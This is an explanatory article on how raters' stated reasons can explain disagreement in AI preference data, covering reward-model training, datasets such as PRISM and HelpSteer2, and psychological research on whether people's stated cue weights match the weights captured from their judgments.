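# Using raters' stated reasons to explain and repair disagreement in preference data

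## What is preference data, and how do raters give reasons for it?

Preference data records which of two or more AI answers to a prompt a person preferred, or what score the person gave each answer. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use this data late in training to make a model that already writes fluently give answers people like. Raters, also called annotators, supply the judgments, mostly as paid crowdworkers or contractors. The standard way to train on this data is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a separate model, called a reward model, to score an answer to a prompt with one number, which is higher for answers that raters would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

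Two raters who see the same pair of answers often choose differently. One may have missed a mistake, they may have read the prompt differently, or they may like different kinds of answer. A developer would want to handle each case differently, but the recorded choice looks the same in all of them. Several datasets also include the raters' own reasons, which a developer might use to tell the cases apart.

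### From choices to a reward model

To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

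Training then minimises a penalty, which for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is largest when the model confidently favours the rejected answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives typical values of 0.31 for a gap of 1 in favour of the chosen answer, 1.31 for the same gap in favour of the rejected answer, and 3.05 for a gap of 3 in favour of the rejected answer. Where raters score each answer separately, developers can instead train the model to predict the score by minimising squared error.

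Suppose four raters compare the same pair and three of them pick A. Under majority voting, the developer records one win for A, just as if the raters had been unanimous, and the penalty keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens. Under pooling, the developer keeps all four choices, and the total penalty is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of being preferred, which takes a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the raters split two–two, majority voting has no winner and developers often drop the pair, while pooling pulls the two rewards together. But pooling can't distinguish disagreement between raters from uncertainty within each rater. A gap of 1.1 fits four wavering raters as well as it fits three who firmly want A and one who firmly wants B.

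In practice pooling helps less than this arithmetic suggests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority votes and on pooled labels, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. On pairs from the MultiPref dataset where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the majority-vote model gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.79, and the pooled model 0.67. Both kinds of model favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where raters split. The team also tested whether small reward gaps could identify the split pairs. The majority-vote model scored 0.46 and the pooled model 0.44, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. AI models used as raters also fail to separate the two kinds of pair. One of them named a winner in 73.8% of the split pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones.

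### Four ways of asking why

A rater can state a reason before seeing any answer. In an importance rating, the rater reports how much a quality such as factual accuracy matters in general. These stated weights are easy to collect and to compare between people. Researchers could also check them against the weights implied by a person's choices to see whether people know what they reward. But importance ratings cannot explain any single choice, because they are not about a particular answer.

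Reasons rated after a choice are closer to the choice itself. The rater marks how much each quality on a list counted in picking this answer over the others. This could show what the rater believes decided the choice, but only if the list includes it. For example, a rater who picked an answer because it was shorter can't report that if length is not on the list.

Free-text explanations don't limit raters to a fixed menu of reasons. A rater can mention length, point to an error, or describe how they understood an ambiguous prompt, and this last kind of information is very hard to get from a menu. However, someone has to code the text, and omissions are hard to interpret. A rater who never mentions tone may not have cared about it, or may have responded to it without noticing.

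Raters give reasons indirectly when they score separate criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, before giving an overall verdict. An analyst then works out from many such records how the criteria combine. These scores are especially useful for explaining disagreements. If two raters both find answer A more truthful and answer B more harmless but still choose differently, they probably weigh the two criteria differently. If they disagree about which answer is more truthful, they see the answers themselves differently.

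### What the main datasets asked

PRISM is the dataset with the most kinds of reasons from each person. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first used sliders to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The software stored each response as a number from 0 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on earlier ones. Participants then held up to about six conversations on topics of their choice. In each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

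After each conversation, participants filled in two more rounds of sliders about the answer they had rated highest. One round covered how well the answer had performed ("The response was well-written"), and the other covered why they had chosen it ("I chose this response because it was well-written"). The same qualities appear in all three rounds, which makes PRISM well suited to testing stated reasons. Participants also wrote open feedback on the whole conversation, averaging 29 words.

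Some features of PRISM's design limit what its reasons can show. Raters scored perceived performance only for the winning answer, not for the losing ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that they gave these scores after the full conversation, though the questions concerned its first turn. Importance ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, with means of 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality, though the mean for agreement with the participant's values was 54.2. People differed more over values, safety and creativity than over helpfulness and factuality. Kirk and colleagues noted that reasons correlate strongly with perceived performance and only weakly with stated importance. Finally, every participant wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same answers.

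MultiPref has that overlap. *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the dataset to train reward models, describes 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two raters with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each rater compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall, and marked the preference as clear or slight. About 26% of the judgments were ties. The official label for each pair is the majority vote.

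NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets include scores for individual criteria. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced these scores in *HelpSteer* out of concern that reward models were learning to favour long answers because nothing in the data specified what made an answer helpful. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people score every answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness and helpfulness scores correlate at 0.94, so either adds little to the other.

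After scoring both answers, the HelpSteer2 raters chose between them on a six-step scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and wrote a justification. NVIDIA released these choices later in 2024 as HelpSteer2-Preference. An AI classifier labelled 77.5% of a representative set of justifications as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% as discussing correctness, and only 5.9% as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that raters attended to substance, but the rating guidelines weaken that evidence. Raters were told to put instruction-following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and a rater who has absorbed that list will write justifications that match it, whatever the real reason for the choice. PRISM, by contrast, gave its participants no guidelines about what makes a good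 answer.

NVIDIA's team also removed much of the disagreement before release. Agreement between raters in HelpSteer2-Preference started at 0.49 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.88 after the team kept only the three most similar judgments per pair, dropped pairs whose judgments were still far apart, and set aside pairs that averaged out to a tie. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied similar filters to a larger collection of 40,476 samples, again with short justifications. They explain that a large remaining spread suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important, but the filter treats both cases the same way.

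The Community Alignment dataset has several raters judge the same prompts and includes written reasons for some of their choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters picked the best of four answers and explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. By default, language models rarely gave even one answer in four that leaned toward traditional values, and raters' choices cannot show disagreement about values on which the answers do not differ. The team therefore prompted a model to write several answers at once that "represent diverse values".

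### How often raters disagree, and over what

*Diverging Preferences*, first released in October 2024, is still the most detailed account of disagreement in such data. It uses the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that HelpSteer2's makers had filtered out. It counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. At least one rater on each side had a strong preference in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The HelpSteer2 figures are based on differences between separate helpfulness scores, not on direct choices, so the two datasets are only roughly comparable.

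To find the causes, the authors read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Three authors then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The table gives the shares for categories outside the refusal class. Verbosity, format, taste and complexity all belong to response style.

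| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer introduces itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Gold or silver necklace as a gift: 356 words against 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two hot pot styles, as a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
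| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat explained at two technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | A wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Raters also disagreed over whether a model should refuse a request at all, such as one to design a video game about overthrowing the US government, and over which of two differently worded refusals was better. The authors conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that it is therefore a mistake to treat dissent as noise.

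The broad conclusion seems sound, but the individual shares are less certain because the authors assigned the causes themselves without asking the raters. When one answer is seven times as long as the other, verbosity is an obvious explanation for the disagreement, but the raters may have disagreed about something else in the text. The answers also came from models from 2024 or earlier, and the share of errors in particular may differ for current models.

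In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared MultiPref raters' overall choices with judgments on individual criteria. They counted an answer as the winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they applied this rule to a rater's own judgments, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other raters' judgments, the rate rose to 28.8%. Using a single other rater's judgments instead of the average produced nearly the same increase.

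The rule gives a verdict only when no criterion favors the other answer, so the verdict does not depend on how heavily a rater weighs helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as long as each has some weight. Different priorities among the three therefore cannot explain the 28.8%. Either the raters judged the answers differently on the criteria themselves, or they chose an answer first and filled in the criteria to match, and the 0.6% is consistent with both explanations.

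A developer's next step depends on why raters disagree. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish noise from signal. Noise comes from inattention, slips and unclear guidelines, and should be fixed. Signal reflects real differences in raters' experience and belief, and should be preserved in training. This distinction is hard to apply to a particular pair of answers. Raters' stated reasons might help if they accurately describe what drives the raters' judgments and also separate the causes of disagreement. Accurate reasons don't always separate the causes, because two raters can both accurately say "it was more helpful" about opposite choices.

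## How can a stated reason be tested against a rater's judgments?

To check a stated reason, researchers need evidence of what drives a rater's judgments other than the rater's own account. Psychologists who study doctors, livestock judges and other experts have long taken this evidence from the judgments themselves. They collect many judgments from one person, estimate how much each feature of the cases affected those judgments, and compare the estimates with what the person says mattered.

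### Cues, perceived attributes and judgments

The method grew out of the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for perception and Kenneth Hammond and others extended to judgment in general. People often have to judge things they cannot observe, so they rely on observable cues, each only loosely related to the thing being judged. In Brunswik's diagram, the cues stand between the thing and the judgment, like a lens between an object and its image.

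In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) applied both halves of the model to 97 nurses and nursing students, who judged from five cues, including heart rate and temperature, whether hospital patients were at risk of acute deterioration. The cases came from real records showing which patients had gone into intensive care, needed resuscitation or died, so the researchers could compare how strongly each cue correlated with the outcome and with the judgments. On written cases, temperature carried about 15% of the total weight in participants' judgments but 5% in the model of outcomes.

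Preference data rarely includes an outcome of this kind, because no record shows which of two AI answers was really better. Researchers can use a second rater's judgments in place of the outcome, then use an equation to break down the agreement between the two raters. More often they model only the judgment side, which Harries (1995) describes as a one-sided lens model in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*. This approach is usually called policy capturing, because it describes the "policy" a person uses to turn cues into judgments.

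With AI answers, there is an extra step between the cues and the judgment. Chen and colleagues describe readers as inferring qualities such as informativeness from an answer's cues. One cue can affect several perceived qualities, so a long answer may seem more informative but less clear. Raters mostly cite these qualities ("it was more helpful"), while analysts mostly measure cues, such as the number of words. Any comparison of raters' reasons with these measurements therefore depends on how well the analyst has matched cues to qualities.

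### Capturing a rater's weights

The analyst first chooses the cues. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of back pain, Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018) picked five from articles, textbooks, medical records and interviews with doctors. The list should also include cues that people might respond to without mentioning them, since the regression can only give weight to cues on the list.

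Next, each person judges many cases in which the cues vary. Dwyer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least five cases per cue. An analyst who writes the cases can vary the cues independently, which makes their effects much easier to separate. With real AI answers, the analyst has to accept whatever combinations of cues the models produced.

The analyst then fits a separate regression to each person's judgments. For ratings, the usual form is linear:

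y = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_K x_K + e

Here y is the rating, x_1 to x_K are the values of the K cues, w_1 to w_K are the captured weights, b is a constant and e is whatever the cues leave unexplained. For choices between two answers, the analyst uses the logistic form:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ w_k (x_Ak − x_Bk))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, where σ turns a gap in reward into a probability. But the analyst now fits it to one person and writes each answer's reward as a weighted sum of its cues. A cue on which the two answers are equal has no effect on the choice. The overall size of the weights reflects how predictable the rater is. If an answer is one unit better on a cue with a weight of 0.9 and equal on everything else, the rater picks it 71% of the time. Doubling all the weights raises that to 86% without changing the rater's priorities. Analysts should therefore compare captured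 and stated weights by their relative sizes and signs.

Researchers have most often measured stated weights by asking people to divide 100 points among the cues, a method that goes back to 1960. Others have used rating scales, slices of a pie chart, or comparisons between two cues at a time. Asking about direction as well as importance is useful because a rater who calls length "very important" could want either long answers or short ones.

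Suppose a rater states weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for concision and 0.1 for warmth, and the weights captured from their choices are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6. The correlation between the two sets depends on how far each weight is from its set's mean, which is 0.33 for the stated weights and 0.4 for the captured ones. Multiplying the two deviations for each cue and adding the products gives 0.11. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, √(0.127 × 0.78), gives a correlation of about 0.35.

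That figure leaves out most of what a developer would want to know. The rater is right that accuracy matters most to them, but they greatly understated warmth and got the sign of concision wrong, since they choose the longer answer when other things are equal. If two answers are equally accurate, but A is two units more concise and B is one unit warmer, the stated weights give A a 62% chance of being chosen, while the captured weights give it 23%.

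### A clinical example

Harries asked 35 British general practitioners to judge hypothetical patients on a computer. The doctors did up to three tasks, each with 130 patients described by 13 cues, and rated from 0 to 100% how likely they were to prescribe a treatment. The first task concerned a drug to lower cholesterol, and its cues included cholesterol level, age, smoking, diabetes, occupation and the patient's attitude to treatment. The other two concerned hormone replacement therapy and drugs to prevent migraine. Harries generated the cases at random and kept the correlation between any two cues below 0.20.

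After each task, the doctors said which end of each cue's range would make them more likely to prescribe. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much the cue had influenced their decisions. About ten months later, most of them judged the first 30 patients of a task again so that Harries could measure their consistency. The table gives averages across doctors. Fit is R², the share of the variation in a doctor's judgments that a set of weights accounts for.

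| | Cholesterol | Migraine | Hormone therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 33 | 34 | 12 |
| Fit of captured weights | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fit of stated weights | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Correlation of stated and captured weights | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of first and repeated judgments | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Captured weights always fit at least as well as stated ones on the cases used to estimate them, because the regression finds the weights that fit those cases best. For a fairer comparison, researchers test both on new cases. In the studies Harries reviewed that did this, captured weights still predicted better.

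A linear rule can fit each judge well even when the judges disagree with each other. In the back-pain study, 28 Irish doctors rated 34 versions of the same patient, and the rules fitted to each doctor's ratings had a median R² of 0.80 for severity and 0.74 for the risk of future disability. When judging severity, one doctor put 90% of the weight on the patient's mobility and another put 98% on current pain. A linear rule fit both doctors well, with R² just above 0.8 for each, but a single regression on their combined judgments would have described neither. Dwyer and colleagues did not ask for stated weights, so we can't tell from their study whether either doctor knew how they were weighting the information.

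### Measuring self-insight

Correlating the stated weights with the captured weights is the most direct measure. It ignores differences in scale, so it works even when stated weights add up to 100 and captured weights do not. But it rests on very few data points. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes. They warn that a correlation over nine attributes is noisy for any one person, though the average over many people is informative. Around half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute and could score close to 1 just by naming it, so the researchers repeated the analysis without them. The correlation is also undefined for anyone who rates every attribute as equally important, and Chen and colleagues had to leave out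 33 PRISM participants for this reason.

The second measure is how well the stated weights predict the person's judgments, and it can give quite a different answer from the first. If the three cues in the worked example are uncorrelated and vary equally, predictions from the stated weights correlate at 0.67 with predictions from the captured weights, although the weights themselves correlate at only 0.35. But giving all three cues the same weight, which requires no self-insight, produces a correlation of 0.62. Stated weights should therefore always be compared with equal weights as well as with captured ones.

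How well stated weights predict a rater's judgments depends on the rater's consistency as well as their self-insight. The stated weights of Harries's doctors fit their judgments better on the migraine task (0.36) than on the cholesterol task (0.21). This is more likely because the migraine judgments were easier for any linear rule to predict than because the doctors understood themselves better on that task. The correlations between stated and captured weights are almost the same for both tasks, and dividing the fit of the stated weights by the fit of the captured weights removes most of the gap, giving 0.56 for migraine and 0.50 for cholesterol.

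Some people may know their own policy but be bad at putting numbers on it. To allow for this, Reilly and Doherty showed students several sets of captured weights and asked them to pick out their own. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, reports that seven of 11 students succeeded in the first study and 35 of 77 in the second. However, the researchers had replaced every statistically non-significant weight with a zero, and most students said they had used the pattern of zeros in their search. Beckstead objects that this pattern depended on an arbitrary significance threshold and on how well the regression fit each student. Recognition also gets harder the more alike the policies are, however well people know their own. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors were no better at picking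 out the policies they had stated than the ones captured from their judgments, so a failure to recognise captured weights is weak evidence against self-insight.

None of these measures shows whether a person who answered accurately noticed what they were doing while they chose or worked it out afterwards from their choices, as a stranger could. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each person's choices to an observer and paying the observer to guess the weights. The people who made the choices were more accurate than the observers.

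This control is useful for preference data even if one does not care about introspection. A developer already has the raters' choices, so if an observer or a statistical model can recover the weights from those choices as well as raters can report them, asking raters for their weights adds nothing.

### Why an accurate reason can fail the test

A mismatch between stated and captured weights may be the analyst's fault. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) argues that these studies try to recover a person's policy twice, once by statistics and once by asking, and that either attempt can go wrong. Rakow's best evidence comes from a formula that used seven cues to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place, so the policy was known exactly. When Rakow's team put the formula's predictions through the same regression as the human judgments, only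 five cues came out as reliably used. By the usual standard, a person who used all seven cues and correctly said so would have been judged to overestimate how many they used.

Correlated cues are one way the statistics can go wrong. If longer answers are usually also more accurate, the regression has few cases that show which of the two a rater was responding to. The standard error of a weight, for cues and judgments scaled to a standard deviation of 1, is

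SE = √[(1 − R²) / ((1 − R²_k)(m − K − 1))]

where m is the number of judgments, K the number of cues, and R²_k the share of cue k's variation that the other cues can predict. If an analyst used HelpSteer2's closely correlated helpfulness and correctness scores as cues, R²_k would be about 0.88. The standard errors of their weights would be almost three times as large as with uncorrelated scores. To make up for that, a rater would have to supply between eight and nine times as many judgments. Estimates this loose can easily give most of the credit to the wrong cue, or even turn a small positive weight negative.

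Raters and analysts can also mean different things by "important". Suppose a rater takes off three points for every factual error and adds 0.01 points for every extra word. The rater could truthfully say that accuracy matters far more than length. But suppose nearly all the answers are accurate, so the number of errors has a standard deviation of only 0.1, while length has a standard deviation of 100 words. A change of one standard deviation then shifts the rating by 0.3 points for errors and by a full point for length. An analyst who standardises the cues, as most do, will conclude that length matters more. Both are right, because the rater means the effect of a single error or word, and the analyst means the effect of a typical difference between these answers.

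*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues for unstandardised weights, here the three points per error. The researchers captured the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation between the cues. Unstandardised weights did not change significantly from one pattern to another, while standardised weights and simple correlations did. But a weight per error and a weight per word are in different units, so ranking them requires deciding how many words are comparable to one error. One remedy is to give raters a range to consider, as Harries did by showing the doctors both ends of each cue's range. With general importance ratings like those in PRISM, each person has to imagine a range.

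Omitting a cue can reverse the sign of another cue's captured weight. In the worked example, the rater claimed to value concision with a weight of 0.3, but the regression gave −0.3. Suppose the rater also values completeness with a weight of 1, the analyst did not measure it, and each extra unit of concision comes with 0.6 units less completeness. The regression weight for concision then combines its own effect with the effect of the lost completeness: 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. In that case, the rater does value concision as claimed, but the shorter answers in the data tended to leave things out.

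People may also judge without adding up cues. Someone might reject any answer with a factual error and only then look at style, or decide on one attribute and ignore the rest. Morris and colleagues fitted several such rules to each person's choices and found that a plain weighted sum was the best fit for only 40% of people. Earlier studies that assumed a weighted sum for everyone may therefore have marked accurate reports as wrong. The size of this problem probably depends on the task. Someone who consistently follows a nonlinear rule should give similar judgments when cases are repeated, but a linear regression should fit those judgments poorly. Harries looked for doctors like this and found none. On the migraine task, the regression accounted for 64% of the variation and the repeated judgments correlated at 0.71, which leaves little for a more complicated rule to explain.

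With too few judgments, an analyst may miss a cue that a person uses. Beckstead takes a textbook case with six cues and 30 judgments, in which one cue had a standardised weight of 0.295. The weight was not statistically significant, so by the usual convention an analyst would conclude that the judge ignored that cue. But if the true weight was that large, a study of this size would detect it only 42% of the time. By the same convention, seven livestock judges appeared to use an average of 10.1 out of 11 cues when they rated descriptions of 128 pigs, but only 0.9 when they made 16 judgments from photographs of pigs. Beckstead calculated that many of the cues were more strongly related to the judgments in the smaller experiment. Studies in this literature commonly find that people claim to use more cues than they do, and at least part of that finding could come from counting only significant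 weights.

The last problem is specific to reasons about perceived attributes. A rater may be right that they value factual answers, but the analyst has to measure factuality from the text, and a poor measure will have little relation to the ratings. Chen and colleagues tested for this by measuring each attribute in three ways. The first measure was a single text feature designed to match the wording of the survey item. The second combined all 12 of their text features, weighting each by how well it predicted participants' scores for that attribute. The third used other participants' average perceptions of the model that wrote the answer, rather than the text. If stated priorities match the ratings better as the measure gets closer to what people perceive, the poor match with the first measure was at least partly a measurement problem.

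Using the rater's own scores for each attribute could produce a match even if the attribute had no influence, because someone who likes an answer may score it highly on everything. Other people's perceptions avoid this problem but are less precise. Here they describe a model's answers in general, while the rater was judging a particular one.

### How unreliable weights limit the correlation

Even if the analyst avoids all of these problems, both sets of weights contain random error. A rater asked again next week would divide the 100 points somewhat differently, and another set of judgments would produce different captured weights. The attenuation formula from psychological testing gives the effect on their correlation:

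observed r = true r × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of captured weights)

Reliability is the expected correlation between two independent measurements of the same weights. If the reliabilities of the stated and captured weights are 0.8 and 0.5, the square root of their product is 0.63, so a rater with perfect self-insight would score 0.63 on average. A rater whose true correlation is 0.7 would score 0.44 on average.

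The number of judgments strongly affects how closely stated and captured weights can correlate. On the cholesterol task, Harries's averages imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each captured weight, while the weights varied across cues with a standard deviation of roughly 0.17. That puts the captured weights' reliability at about 0.8 and the highest possible correlation at about 0.9, even if the stated weights were perfectly reliable. With 30 patients instead of 130, the standard error would be about 0.19 and the highest possible correlation would fall to about 0.6, so the doctors could not have reached their actual average of 0.66, however well they knew their own weights.

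A researcher can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling. This works reasonably well when reliability is high, but when reliability is low, the division magnifies any error in the estimates and can produce correlations above 1.

Existing preference datasets usually have too few judgments per rater for these tests. The PRISM participants whom Chen and colleagues analysed rated an average of 21 answers each, across about six conversations. Comparing answers only within a conversation uses one degree of freedom per conversation, and estimating weights for 12 features uses 12 more. A separate regression for each person would have about three left, so a low correlation for one participant would be almost no evidence about that person's self-insight.

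What such data can support is a test across many raters at once. Instead of estimating everyone's weights separately, Chen and colleagues ask whether people who give an attribute higher priority also reward it more. In its simplest form, the model is

w_ik = w_k + γ_k s_ik

where w_ik is the weight that rater i gives to cue k, w_k is the average weight, s_ik is the priority the rater stated relative to other raters, and γ_k is the strength of the link between the two. Random errors in the individual captured weights largely cancel out over a thousand or more people, so they make γ_k less precise without pulling it toward zero. Errors in the stated priorities do pull it toward zero. The test also gives up something that policy capturing was designed to provide, because a positive γ_k shows that stated priorities are informative on average but not which raters' reasons a developer can believe.

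## How well do people know what drives their own judgments?

Since about 1960, psychologists have compared the weights people say they give to different cues with the weights inferred from their judgments. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and concluded that every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies. People overstated the importance of minor cues and understated the importance of the few that most influenced their judgments.

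They also claimed to use more cues than they did. In a 1970 experiment by Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher, 131 students assessed nations using four cues. Harries reports that 98% of the students said they had used all four, but only 26% had. Low statistical power probably explains little of the gap. A regression can miss a cue that someone really uses if it has too few judgments to work with, but each student made 175, which is plenty for four cues.

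Still, people usually knew something about what drove their judgments. In the studies that Harries tabulated, the average correlation between stated and captured weights ranged from 0.20 to about 0.73. Stated weights also tended to predict judgments better than equal weights did, although equal weights did better for 49 of 89 doctors who assessed patients with rheumatoid arthritis.

The way researchers asked for the weights made little difference when Cook and Stewart compared seven methods in 1975. For financial-aid applications with three cues, stated weights accounted for 72% to 76% of the variation in judgments, depending on the method. For graduate-school applications with seven cues, stated weights accounted for 49% to 58%, while captured weights accounted for 67% to 76%. An awkward questionnaire is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the errors.

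### Are stated reasons only plausible theories?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In their account, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, mostly using theories learned from their culture. The explanation is correct when the theory happens to fit the case and wrong when it doesn't. Even a correct explanation could have come from a stranger with the same theory.

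In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had any effect. Unlike knit or weave, position on the table does not seem a sensible reason for liking a stocking.

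Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their experiments. To avoid looking foolish, people may have denied that position affected them. They may also have been right that something else mattered more, since position could tip a choice without fully determining it. The two researchers mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although the researchers were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter.

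Each shopper in the stockings experiment also made just one choice, and the effect of position appeared only when the researchers counted choices across the whole group. A shopper who picked the right-hand pair therefore could not have discovered the pattern from their own behaviour.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that sceptics have mistaken what introspection is about. It argues that introspection is properly about the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process, and that it differs from reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. This may well defend introspection against the stockings experiment, but it doesn't help developers much, because they want raters' reasons in order to learn the causes.

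Nisbett and Wilson describe a more demanding test, run by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. Some versions of the file said that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. Some participants also expected to meet her. All participants rated her on four qualities and said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Separate observers, who never saw the file, predicted the effects from one-line descriptions.

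| Quality judged | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where people widely share a theory of what should count. Observers were just as accurate about intelligence, at 0.98. On the other three qualities, both groups made much the same mistakes.

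These correlations rest on five factors and group averages. Each participant read only one version of the file, so the experiment could not measure how much a factor mattered to that person. If one participant was unusually impressed by academic records and knew it, the averages would not reveal that self-knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that people share mistaken theories about what influences judgments in general. It is much weaker evidence on whether they know how they differ from other people, which is what matters for explaining disagreement between raters.

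In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. The teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said the irritating features had made them like the teacher less, when in fact disliking the teacher had made the features seem irritating. Raters who score separate criteria could make the same mistake if they dislike an AI answer and then mark it down for clarity.

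Policy-capturing studies usually found some match between stated and captured weights. Nisbett and Wilson explained this by noting that most participants were clinical psychologists or stockbrokers, who had learned explicit rules for weighing information. These experts could probably have stated accurate weights before seeing any cases. The same may be true of raters who have studied a developer's guidelines.

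They therefore proposed checking whether a person's report is a better predictor of the captured weights than the weights that person stated before the task, attributed to a typical colleague, or had been taught.

### Where doctors' stated weights went wrong

The general practitioners Harries tested knew moderately well which cues affected their prescribing, but when they were wrong, they had usually overrated a cue's importance. Cues that a doctor rated as unimportant nearly always had little effect on that doctor's prescribing, while those rated as important sometimes had a large effect and sometimes almost none.

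The table shows four cues from the cholesterol task, which 33 doctors completed. An effect is detectable if it was statistically significant in the individual doctor's regression.

| Cue | Doctors who said it favoured prescribing | Average rating (0–10) | Doctors with a detectable effect | Average captured weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 33 | 8.7 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Family history of heart disease | 30 | 6.2 | 7 | 0.06 |
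| Signs of hardened arteries | 27 | 5.2 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Patient's willingness to be treated | 26 | 5.0 | 16 | 0.17 |

Doctors rated family history about 70% as highly as cholesterol level, but its average captured weight was only about 16% as large. Low statistical power might explain why family history had no detectable effect on individual doctors' judgments, but it is less likely to explain the low average, because random errors largely cancel out across 33 doctors. The patient's attitude had almost three times the weight of family history, yet doctors rated it lower. This would make sense if doctors based their ratings partly on medical knowledge, since family history is a textbook risk factor for heart disease and the patient's attitude is not.

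The pattern across doctors also fits that explanation. Doctors misjudged some cues significantly more than others, but they did not differ significantly from one another in how far they misjudged cues. If the errors depended on how good each doctor was at introspection, we would expect the opposite.

Shared theories can also hide disagreement. Harries predicted each doctor's decisions from their weights, then measured how well the predictions for different doctors agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.62 with stated weights and 0.46 with captured weights on the cholesterol task, and 0.63 and 0.53 on the hormone-therapy task. On the migraine task, where the captured policies were most alike, the figures were 0.75 and 0.76. Random error in the captured weights probably accounts for some of the difference, because it makes doctors look less alike. But a developer who relied on stated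 weights could still underestimate how much raters' priorities differ.

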